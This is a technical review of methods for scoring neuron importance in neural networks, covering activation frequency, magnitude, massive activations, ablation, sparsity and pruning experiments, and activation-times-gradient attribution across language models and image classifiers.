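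One of the six neurons is most active on repeated text, where a model can become very sure of what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, they capped this neuron's activation at its average for the first copy. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible tokens, fell by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong.

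Stolfo and colleagues inferred from these neurons' long output vectors that the neurons must do something useful, because weight decay would otherwise have shortened the vectors, and the ablations supported this. But the product of activation and vector length cannot distinguish a neuron that picks the next token from one that only adjusts confidence. Someone who ranked neurons by this product and then checked accuracy would find high-ranking neurons whose removal hardly changes which token the model predicts.

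### Huge values that hardly vary

The largest activations in many language models are in the residual stream, not in MLP neurons. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry of the stream whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the researchers found at most four in a short text. These were in two fixed dimensions, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

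These values barely change between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15.

Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent. Sun and colleagues concluded that these activations act as fixed biases that the model needs.

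*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two replacements in a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
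| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

All five models have activations that meet the size criterion, but the effect of removing them ranges from performance far worse than random guessing to almost no damage. The effect varies as widely in the Gemma 3 family, whose largest activations exceed the limit of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which massive activations a model needs. Removal tended to be harmful when the values rose quickly in the first few layers, stayed level and fell quickly at the end, but there were exceptions.

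Replacing massive activations with their average was harmless, but as with neuron B, the result depends on which tokens the average covers. Sun and colleagues averaged over only the places where massive activations occur, and replaced the values only there. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, so the average over all 4,096 tokens of a sequence would be near −0.3 if the values on the other tokens were close to zero. Using that average on the first token would be nearly the same as removing the activation. The experiment therefore shows that the exact value carries almost no information, although the model depends on a huge value being there.

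Variance, the usual correction for a constant output, does not fully solve the problem either. The standard deviation of 141 in LLaMA2-7B is 700 times the size of a median entry, yet removing all of that variation did not change perplexity on Wikipedia text. Normalisation may explain this. On these tokens, two entries account for nearly all of the stream's length, so if both grow by 5 percent, the divisor also grows by 5 percent and the next layer receives almost the same input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalisation turns such tokens into nearly constant inputs.

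MLP neurons produce these very large values. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the hidden units of a feed-forward block, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to a small number of early blocks. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, so when its gate sum is large and positive, doubling both sums roughly quadruples the activation. A few neurons can therefore turn a moderately strong input into an enormous output.

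*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a single entry that sets off this process in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The entry is in the input to an early MLP block and has a value of 8.81 on the first token. The researchers set it to other values and measured the share of attention that the first token received in the next block. The share stayed near 89 percent for all values down to −2.5, then fell to about 46 percent at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations disappeared. An entry of 8.81 would not stand out in a ranking by size. Zero ablation would miss it too, because zero lies in the range where the share stays near 89 percent.

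Researchers still disagree about what massive activations are for. Sun and colleagues connect them with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite having little bearing on the text. When they trained GPT-2 with extra bias terms built into attention, massive activations did not form. Owen and colleagues found that this fix does not work in every model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training that suppresses massive activations while attention sinks persist. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sinks entirely makes models worse, but weakening them moderately makes models better. If so, training does not produce the activation size at which the model performs best.

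Someone pruning a model can easily replace a large output that never varies, using a bias if it appears on every token or a value specific to the first position if it appears only there. In both cases, magnitude gives some indication of how much damage deleting the output without a replacement would cause, though this indication can be wrong, as it is for Phi-4. Magnitude doesn't measure how much of the output depends on the text.

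### Peak activation

Peak activation has all these problems and some of its own, because it depends on a single token. B, which fires 50 times at 20, has the same peak as a neuron that fires 49 times at 0.5 and once at 20, but the second neuron's conditional magnitude is 0.89. Even the top ten examples would give a poor idea of the other 40. In a model with massive activations, the peak may also fall on the document's first token, where a neuron that helps produce the massive activations would reach nearly the same enormous value whatever the text.

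A neuron's peak activation can only stay the same or rise as the dataset grows. How fast it rises depends on the shape of the neuron's activation distribution. For two invented neurons, the table gives the value that activations exceed once per sample on average, assuming tokens are independent. The first neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The second neuron's activations are all positive and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a longer tail.

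| Tokens in the sample | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| 10 million | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| 10 billion | 19.4 | 23.0 |

The bell-curve neuron ranks first on the small sample and second on the large one, although neither neuron has changed. Any threshold set as a fraction of the peak, one of the conventions Cammarata mentions, changes when the peak does. With a threshold at a tenth of the peak, the bell-curve neuron's activation frequency is about 70 percent on the small sample and 52 percent on the large one.

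A neuron's highest activation in a corpus can understate how strongly the neuron can fire, even when the corpus has 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model, and used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of that size. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write text that matches a given direction in another model's residual stream. For most of the held-out languages and subjects, its text matched better than the best examples from a search of 10 million tokens. Feng studied directions rather than neurons, but a search for a neuron's peak activation has the same limitation, because it can find only text that is in the corpus.

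The inputs that activate a neuron also do not necessarily show what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap discuss a Llama neuron that promotes "John" and note that an automated description of when it activates does not mention the name.

A high percentile of a neuron's activations is more stable than the maximum. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 10,000 activations lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a new sample from the same source would barely change it. But if a neuron is active on only one token in 100,000, the 99.9th percentile falls in its inactive range. In the same sample, that neuron is active on about 100 tokens, which is enough to roughly estimate its conditional magnitude if the tokens come from different documents.

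## Tests of whether a neuron's effect lies in its strongest activations

Researchers who judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it most assume that its strongest activations account for most of its effect. Some experiments test this by ablating neurons one at a time and recording which inputs the ablation affects. Others remove all of a model's weak activations at once and measure how much worse the model performs. The results seem to conflict. In an image classifier, most of the average neuron's effect fell on inputs outside its top 10 percent, but a language model became only slightly worse when researchers removed the weakest 92 percent of the activations in its experts.

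### One neuron across all its inputs

Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time. A channel applies one set of weights at every position of an image and outputs a grid of activations. The researchers treated each channel as a single neuron and used the average over the grid as its activation. They ran the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and calculated the channel's impact on each image:

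impact = ½ × (correct answers lost / all correct answers + loss added / total loss)

"Correct answers lost" is 1 if the ablation turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The totals are those of the intact network over the whole dataset. The researchers then sorted the images from the channel's highest activation to its lowest. For the top share β of the images, they defined

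Top Impact(β) = sum of |impact| over the top β of images / sum of |impact| over all images

Suppose that, for each of neurons A, B and C, ablation has the same effect on every input where the neuron fires. B's Top Impact would then reach 100 percent at the top 0.5 percent of inputs. A's would be 20 percent at the top 10 percent of inputs and 100 percent at the top half. C has the same activation on every input, so its Top Impact would always equal β.

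The table gives the average Top Impact for the channels in the first convolution, in the four groups of layers that follow it, and in the whole network.

| Top share of images | Conv 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.084% | 0.110% | 0.268% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 0.2% | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 2% | 2.743% | 3.526% | 4.160% | 8.654% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
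| 10% | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 0.2 percent of a channel's activations had about 17 times the impact of an image in the bottom half. But the top 0.2 percent is only 100 images and the bottom half is 25,000, so the bottom half had about 15 times the total effect. These figures are averages, so some channels may still resemble B. The top 2 percent of images carried 10.22 percent of the effect on average, however, so at most about a tenth of the channels can have their whole effect there.

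Neurons' effects were more concentrated in their strongest activations in deeper layers. In the first convolution, an image in the top 0.2 percent had less than twice the impact of one in the bottom half, but in the last group of layers it had about 32 times the impact. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that many units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer mattered mainly to a few classes.

Some methods for describing neurons use only their strongest activations. MILAN, for example, uses 15 images per neuron, which carried 0.26 percent of the average channel's effect. Weaker activations can also reflect different content from the strongest ones. One channel in the last group responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng call these two distinct roles, although sled dogs are associated with both. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural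 Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise argues that labelling a unit by its extreme activations works for many purposes but misses valuable information about its behaviour.

The impact score may make the effect look more even than it is. Half of the score depends on whether an answer flips. Suppose the network gets 40,000 images right and its total loss is 45,000. A flipped answer then adds over 100 times as much to the score as a 0.01 change in the loss. If an image is close to the boundary between two classes, a weak activation can flip the answer and count as much as a strong one. The study also used zero ablation, so a channel with a constant output would affect every image, as C does. Mean ablation would remove that part of the effect and might show more concentration in the early layers.

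### Deleting the weak activations on each token

Tigges and colleagues deleted weak activations together in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. In each layer, the router sends a token to experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 neurons with the largest activations on that token and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

If the intact loss were 2, a rise of 2.9 percent would be 0.058, enough to raise perplexity by about 6 percent. Luo and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by only 1 percent when they chose their cutoff, so it is fairly generous to call a 2.9 percent rise in loss modest damage. The rise is also an average, so it would be the same whether the loss rose by 0.058 on every token or by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the others. In a reply to this work, testingthewaters notes that one purpose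 of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about those situations.

The figure of 92.2 percent excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choice and which the deletion did not touch. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. (The numbers fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18 percent of 4,096 + 512.) Ranking all these neurons together, inneratom-ai found that the model needed 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. That would be about 550 neurons per layer instead of 832, which means many of the shared expert's activations were expendable too.

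Setting weak activations to zero has a practical benefit, because the computer does not have to load the weights they would multiply. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) tested TEAL, a method that zeroes small values in the inputs to every weight matrix in a model, including the attention matrices. It sets each cutoff in advance from the distribution of the values' sizes on general text. The table shows perplexity for three of the models they tested.

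| Share deleted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 3.12 | 4.92 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 3.13 | 5.01 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 3.25 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 3.50 | 5.31 |
| 65% | 9.06 | 4.28 | 6.23 |

With TEAL, deleting only 40 percent of the values raised Llama-3-8B's loss by about 3.2 percent, roughly the damage that Tigges and colleagues accepted. The tests left the first half of each context intact, because deletions on the earliest tokens caused most of the damage. The researchers think attention sinks are the likely reason.

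TEAL may be able to delete less because much of what it deletes is not neuron activations. In Llama-3-8B, the inputs to the attention and MLP blocks roughly followed a bell curve. Values inside the blocks, including neuron activations, were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. The half of the values closest to zero accounts for 7.1 percent of the total squared size in a bell curve but 3.3 percent in a Laplace distribution, so a size cutoff can delete more values from a Laplace distribution for the same loss of squared size.

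Szatkowski and colleagues tested the MLP blocks separately. Setting a gated neuron's gate value or input sum to zero on a token deletes the neuron for that token. They ranked neurons by full activation, input sum or gate value, and deleted the smallest first. The table gives the largest share of neurons they could delete while the model kept 99 percent of its average accuracy on nine tasks. The last column is the share kept under the full-activation ranking times the model's total number of neurons.

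| Model | By activation | By input sum | By gate value | Neurons kept per token, by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 39.7% | 28.5% | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.0% | 42.1% | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 345,000 |

In the smallest of these models, ranking neurons by their full activation allowed more than twice as many deletions as ranking them by their gate value, with the same neurons, tasks and permitted damage. This is good evidence that activation size identifies expendable neurons better than either of its factors does.

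Keeping a fixed number of neurons per token worked about as well as keeping enough to make up a fixed fraction of the total activation, whether that total summed sizes, squares or square roots. But all these rules delete the smallest activations first, so their similar results don't show that ranking by size is better than ranking by frequency, for example.

### A smaller share but a larger number

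Tigges and colleagues' figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the deletion in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that they run all their neurons on every token. The study measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. Even the largest dense Gemma model needed a much bigger share than the 12 percent that inneratom-ai found for the Qwen model. The share fell as model size increased in all four dense families, but the number of neurons rose.

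| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls by less than half, so the number needed grows roughly twentyfold. The largest model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. The number needed is also higher in the larger of two mixture-of-experts Granite models, mostly because it has more layers.

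Szatkowski and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 follow the same pattern, although they measured accuracy instead of loss. From the model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 27 billion, the share kept falls from 50 to 26 percent, while the number kept nearly quadruples. The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the share kept is 29 percent at 3 billion parameters, 39 percent at 7 billion and 34 percent at 32 billion.

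The share of neurons that the model needs determines how much work the computer can skip, but their number matters more for explaining a prediction by listing the neurons behind it. When that list has 286,000 neurons, an activation can be far from the strongest on its token and still be one the model needs.

### How both results can hold

Imagine a layer of 1,000 neurons, each with an activation of 10 on 5 percent of tokens and 0.5 on the rest. All the output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. On each token, 50 neurons are at 10 and 950 are at 0.5. Suppose ablating one neuron changes the loss in proportion to its activation, raising it on some tokens and lowering it on others.

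Over 1,000 tokens, the absolute changes from one neuron add up to 500 for its strong activations (50 × 10) and 475 for its weak ones (950 × 0.5). Measured by loss alone, the Top Impact of its top 5 percent of tokens is therefore only 51 percent. If vectors are at right angles, their squared lengths add, so deleting all 950 weak activations on one token removes 950 × 0.25 = 237.5 from a total squared length of 5,237.5, or 4.5 percent. If the damage depends on the squared length, the weak activations hardly matter as a group, although they account for nearly half of each neuron's effect when that neuron is ablated alone.

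The difference arises because Top Impact adds up absolute values, so an ablation that helps on one token never offsets one that hurts on another. Such changes can cancel when an experimenter deletes many activations and averages the loss. They may not cancel, since weak effects in the same direction add up, but the small rise in loss in Qwen suggests that the effects of its weak activations mostly do not add up this way on ordinary text.

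The experiments also rank different things. Top Impact ranks the inputs of one neuron, so every neuron has a top 10 percent. The deletion ranks the neurons of a layer on one token, so it may keep a neuron on every token or on none. For example, if one neuron's activation is always 3, and another's is 2 on its strongest 1 percent of tokens and 0.1 otherwise, a deletion with a cutoff of 2.5 always keeps the first neuron and always removes the second. "The weakest 92.2 percent of activations" are therefore the weakest in the layer on each token, and they can include a neuron's own strongest activations.

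Tigges and colleagues separately claim that individual neurons exert most of their downstream influence on the 6 percent of tokens where their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This claim conflicts more directly with the ResNet-50 results, in which the top 10 percent of images accounted for less than a third of the effect.

The conflict could come from how each study measures influence. In the imaginary layer, the strongest 5 percent of a neuron's activations make up 51 percent of the total size but 95 percent of the total squared size, so nearly all the influence would lie there under a measure that grows with the square. The conflict could also come from differences between the networks. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, which tends to give its activations a longer tail than those of a ReLU channel, and its activations can be strong in both directions. Calculating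 Top Impact for the neurons of a language model would help separate these explanations.

### A low percentile or a small fraction of the peak

The answer also depends on which activations count as weak. Cammarata asks whether to define weak activations by percentiles or by fractions of a neuron's strongest activation, and thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about. Cammarata is inclined to trust the range each neuron has learned rather than standardise all neurons.

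An invented example shows how much the two conventions can differ. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a ship neuron has an activation of 20 on 100 tokens about the Titanic, 4 on 900 tokens about other voyages, 1 on 9,000 tokens about the technology of the period, and 0.05 on the remaining 90,000. A grammar neuron's activations follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so its largest activation in the sample is about 4.4 in absolute value. The table shows what share of tokens each rule counts as strong and how much of each neuron's total squared activation comes from those tokens.

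| Rule for "strong" | Ship neuron: tokens | Ship neuron: squared activation | Grammar neuron: tokens | Grammar neuron: squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 3% by size | 3% | 89% | 3% | 19% |
| Above a tenth of the peak | 1% | 86% | 66% | 98% |

Strong activations account for most of the ship neuron's effect under both rules. They account for most of the grammar neuron's effect only under the peak rule, and only because that rule counts two thirds of the neuron's activations as strong. The claim that most of the effect lies in the strong activations is informative only if those activations are a small share of the total, so a study that uses the peak rule needs to report that share as well. The percentile rule fixes the share in advance, so it can count weak activations as strong. The ship neuron's top 3 percent, for example, includes 2,000 tokens on which its activation is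 only a twentieth of its peak.

The cutoff also affects conclusions about meaning. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but notes that the figure depends partly on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with him. In smaller samples that count only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. The 97 percent figure also uses a looser standard, since a pole with several related jobs would pass.

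Szatkowski and colleagues tested a within-token version of the peak rule, which keeps every activation that is at least a set fraction of the largest one in the layer. It performed worse than the other rules in some settings, perhaps partly because of outliers. If one neuron reaches 1,000 and the fraction is 1 percent, the rule deletes every activation below 10 on that token, including many that it would keep on other tokens.

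### Deletions matched by frequency

These deletions show that a model can do without the small activations on each token. They don't test whether frequency matters, because those activations may come from neurons that activate often, neurons that activate rarely, or both.

Comparing the harm from deleting a group of neurons like A and an equally large group like B would not isolate the effect of frequency, because the groups differ in both activation size and frequency. To isolate it, an experimenter could match the deleted activations in size. One run would delete 100 activations per token, all between 1 and 2, from neurons that are active on more than 20 percent of tokens. A second run would delete 100 activations per token in the same range from neurons that are active on less than 1 percent. If the two deletions did equal damage, knowing a neuron's frequency would not help predict the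 damage once the size of the activation is known.

*Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison, though it deletes weights instead of activations. Units in a spiking network fire in pulses, which can be counted. The study ranked weights by their size, by the spike count of the unit feeding them, or by the product of the two. At low levels of pruning, spike counts alone were enough, because the weights to remove came from units that never fired on the target data. Counts were less useful for choosing among units that did fire. With 80 percent of the weights removed, the network scored 98.4 percent when pruned by the product and 91.6 percent when pruned by the count alone.

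Deleting neurons at random as a baseline would make a deletion result easier to interpret. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) includes such a baseline for a different method of choosing neurons. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, about 0.12 percent of the model, lowered average task performance by 23.5 percent, while zeroing the same number at random did negligible harm. For a smaller deletion of 25 neurons in total, the study also included a group with consistently high activations. A comparable control for deleting weak activations would delete a random 92.2 percent of activations on each token.

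Replacing weak activations with zero raises another problem, because a weak activation may be part of a steady output that the model relies on. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) found that learned constant vectors can recover part of what a model loses when its weak activations are deleted. Some of the damage thus resembles the damage from zeroing neuron C, which a bias could repair. The study both trained the constants and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the perplexity results may overstate the benefit for other text. A direct test would set each weak activation to the neuron's average weak value and compare the damage with the damage from zeroing it.

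The ranking could also account for the neurons' output vectors. Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, whereas the rule in *WINA* would keep those with the largest product of activation size and output-vector length. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues found that ranking by activation size alone worked well in practice. Correcting for vector length may make only a modest difference for neurons. *WiSparse* found especially uneven column lengths in the matrices that produce the attention output and the MLP's input sums, neither of which contains the neurons' output vectors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead select neurons with a gradient-based attribution score, which reflects how the rest of the model uses a neuron's output.

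## Tests of which score ranks neurons as ablation does

Pruning means permanently removing weights or neurons so that a network needs fewer computing resources to run. A pruned neuron is removed for every input, so a developer needs a single score for it, and the damage after removal shows how good the score was. Many of the experiments that check easily computed scores against ablation come from pruning research, though several of them do not test activation frequency.

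### Removing the neurons with the most zeros

*Network Trimming* chose which neurons to remove by frequency alone. In each round, the researchers removed neurons whose share of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, then retrained the network from its surviving weights. In VGG-16, they began with the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. The average neuron in that convolutional layer output zero 93 percent of the time. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three of the six rounds.

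| Round | Neurons left in the two layers | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 512 and 4,096 | 68.4% | – |
| 1 | 488 and 3,477 | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 430 and 2,479 | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 390 and 1,513 | 69.3% | 70.4% |

Each round of pruning lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.4 points before retraining, so even the neurons with the most zero activations contributed something. Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the final network did better than the original with less than half the parameters. But the gain may come from the extra training, which the original did not receive.

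Retraining can also hide the loss of neurons that mattered. When the researchers trimmed eight layers at once, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 26.0 percent, and retraining brought it back to 69.6 percent. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) reports no significant rank correlation between the pruned network's final accuracy and either the size of the removed weights (−0.006) or their attribution score (0.046), which is a further reason to distrust final accuracy as a test.

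The figures from before retraining are therefore better evidence about contribution. They measure the average contribution of a whole group of low-frequency neurons, but these experiments do not compare that group with one chosen at random or by another score.

### Removing one channel at a time

Molchanov and colleagues compared frequency with other scores. They trained VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of bird, then removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, with no retraining in between, and recorded the change in loss. They ranked the channels by the absolute size of this change because pruning in that order preserved more accuracy than pruning by the signed change, which had made the network unstable by removing channels that each seemed slightly harmful.

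They then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking from each score that takes little compute. They repeated the procedure with AlexNet, with a set of flower photographs and with ImageNet. The table gives the within-layer correlations, averaged over layers. Frequency here is the share of positive activations, and the attribution score is the absolute value of activation times gradient.

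| Network and images | Frequency | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Weight size | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

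Frequency did worse than mean activation in all five experiments. In these ReLU networks, mean activation is frequency times conditional magnitude, so the gap between the two columns, which ranges from 0.11 to 0.21, shows how much conditional magnitude adds to frequency. The target was average contribution, which has frequency as a factor, so the comparison should have favoured frequency.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between layers. In VGG-16 on birds, the correlation for frequency was 0.10 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.65 in the last. Mean activation also did best in the last layer, where it and the attribution score both had a correlation of 0.77. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.95 for the attribution score and 0.65 for mean activation.

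On ImageNet, frequency and mean activation were of little use, while weight size did about as well as the attribution score. One possible reason is that the bird and flower networks started out as ImageNet networks, so many of their channels may have had little left to respond to. Any measure of activity can detect idle channels, but a network still doing its original task probably has fewer of them.

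When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the channels of VGG-16 together instead of layer by layer, raw frequency did better than raw mean activation and the raw attribution score on both birds and flowers. On birds, the correlations were 0.43 for frequency, 0.35 for mean activation and 0.14 for attribution. Dividing each score by its overall size in the layer raised these to 0.51 for frequency, 0.64 for mean activation and 0.73 for attribution. Frequency needs less adjustment because it has no unit, whereas the scale of activations and gradients varies from layer to layer. In AlexNet, though, mean activation was ahead of frequency even without the adjustment.

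Noise in the ablation scores probably does not explain frequency's low correlations. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), removal damage measured on training images correlated at 0.957 with damage measured on test images, and the scoring methods ranked in the same order on both. If the earlier measurements were about as stable, a perfect scoring method could have reached a correlation of roughly 0.98.

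### Removing one skill from a language model

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, compared frequency and magnitude directly in language models, for a different purpose. They wanted to remove a model's ability to write code while keeping its ability to predict other text. They gave each MLP neuron the score

score = importance on code / (importance on general text + a small constant)

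and tried four measures of importance: the share of activations above zero, mean size, root mean square and standard deviation. At each of 50 steps, they removed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores in the damaged model. They based each set of scores on 100,000 predictions and recorded how far next-token accuracy had fallen on each kind of text.

Mean size was the most reliable of the four scores. With it, the largest gap between the fall in accuracy on code and on general text was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B, 58.3 in RoBERTa, 52.4 in Galactica-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. In the largest OPT model, accuracy on general text fell by 5 percent when accuracy on code fell by about 35 percent, and by 20 percent when accuracy on code fell by 80 percent. Pochinkov and Schoots published the comparison between the four scores as charts, with exact figures only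 for mean size. They describe the differences between the scores as sometimes marginal, as in OPT, and sometimes substantial, as in Galactica. When they removed general text and kept code instead, the order of the scores changed. Mean size was no longer the best score for MLP neurons, although it was still the most consistent overall.

Dividing a neuron's importance on one kind of text by its importance on another brings the scores closer together. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on 4 percent of code tokens and 1 percent of other tokens, and another has an activation of 5 on 6 percent of code tokens and 3 percent of others. Both are zero on the remaining tokens. Leaving out the small constant, the first neuron's ratio is 4 by frequency, 4 by mean size and 2 by root mean square. The second neuron's ratios are 2, 2 and 1.4. All three scores rank the first neuron higher because each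 neuron fires equally strongly on both kinds of text, so its strength cancels, as does the arbitrary scale of its activations.

The scores can rank neurons differently when the neurons fire more strongly on one kind of text than on the other, or when only some of the scores count certain activations. Galactica's GELU neurons produce small negative activations, which add to mean magnitude but not to frequency, while OPT's ReLU neurons produce none. This may be part of why the choice of score mattered more for Galactica.

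The experiment therefore measured the difference between two slice contributions for groups of removed neurons. It compared frequency directly with the magnitude scores, and in OPT frequency did almost as well. But a neuron can be specific to code and still contribute little to it, so a score can do well at this task without being a good measure of overall importance.

Pochinkov and Schoots also saw perplexity in LLaMA 2 7B rise above 100,000 after only two pruning steps, each removing 0.5 percent of the MLP neurons and 0.5 percent of the attention units. They suspect that they had deleted neurons with very large activations that interact with normalisation.

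Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such units. They added random noise to the embedded text 100 times and scored each unit by how much its activation changed on average. Then they set the top-ranked units to zero one at a time until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Zeroing three units was enough to raise Gemma-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. Zeroing three also ruined a model with 72 billion parameters.

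Most of these critical units were in the output of MLP blocks, so they are entries of the vector that a block adds to the residual stream, not neurons as defined here. A score based on how far an activation moves is higher for units with large activations, and some of the critical units may be the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied. Frequency would be a poor way to find the critical units, because entries of this kind of vector have no off state. The result covers only average contribution under zero ablation at the very top of the ranking, so it does not show whether the score orders the remaining units correctly.

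### Activation times gradient

The attribution score did best in most of Molchanov and colleagues' experiments because it includes information that frequency and magnitude lack. Let m be the quantity a researcher wants to explain, such as the logit of the right answer, and let g be the slope of m with respect to a neuron's activation a on one input. If ablation replaces a with a value r, the first-order estimate is

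change in m ≈ g × (r − a)

For zero ablation this is −g × a, so g × a estimates how much the neuron adds to m. For mean ablation, a's deviation from its mean replaces a.

The slope depends on the neuron's output vector v. A backward pass through the model calculates the slope of m with respect to every entry of the residual stream, which gives a vector s. Raising the activation by a small amount moves the stream along v, so g = v · s and

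attribution score = a × (v · s) = a × length(v) × length(s) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and s. Frequency and magnitude depend only on a, and correcting magnitude for the output vector adds length(v). Only the attribution score includes the angle, which reflects what the rest of the model does with the neuron's output on that input.

Suppose a second neuron fires on the same 50 tokens as neuron B, also with activation 20, and its output vector also has length 1. On one of these tokens, s has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2 with B's output vector, but is at right angles to the second neuron's. B's attribution score is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 and the second neuron's is 0, although the two neurons have the same frequency and the same magnitude by every statistic.

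One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons, so the score takes far less compute than ablating them one by one. The score can be inaccurate because it uses the slope only at the neuron's current activation. In the earlier case where B alone gives the correct token a lead of 10 logits, removing B raises the loss by 0.69, but the estimated increase is 0.0005.

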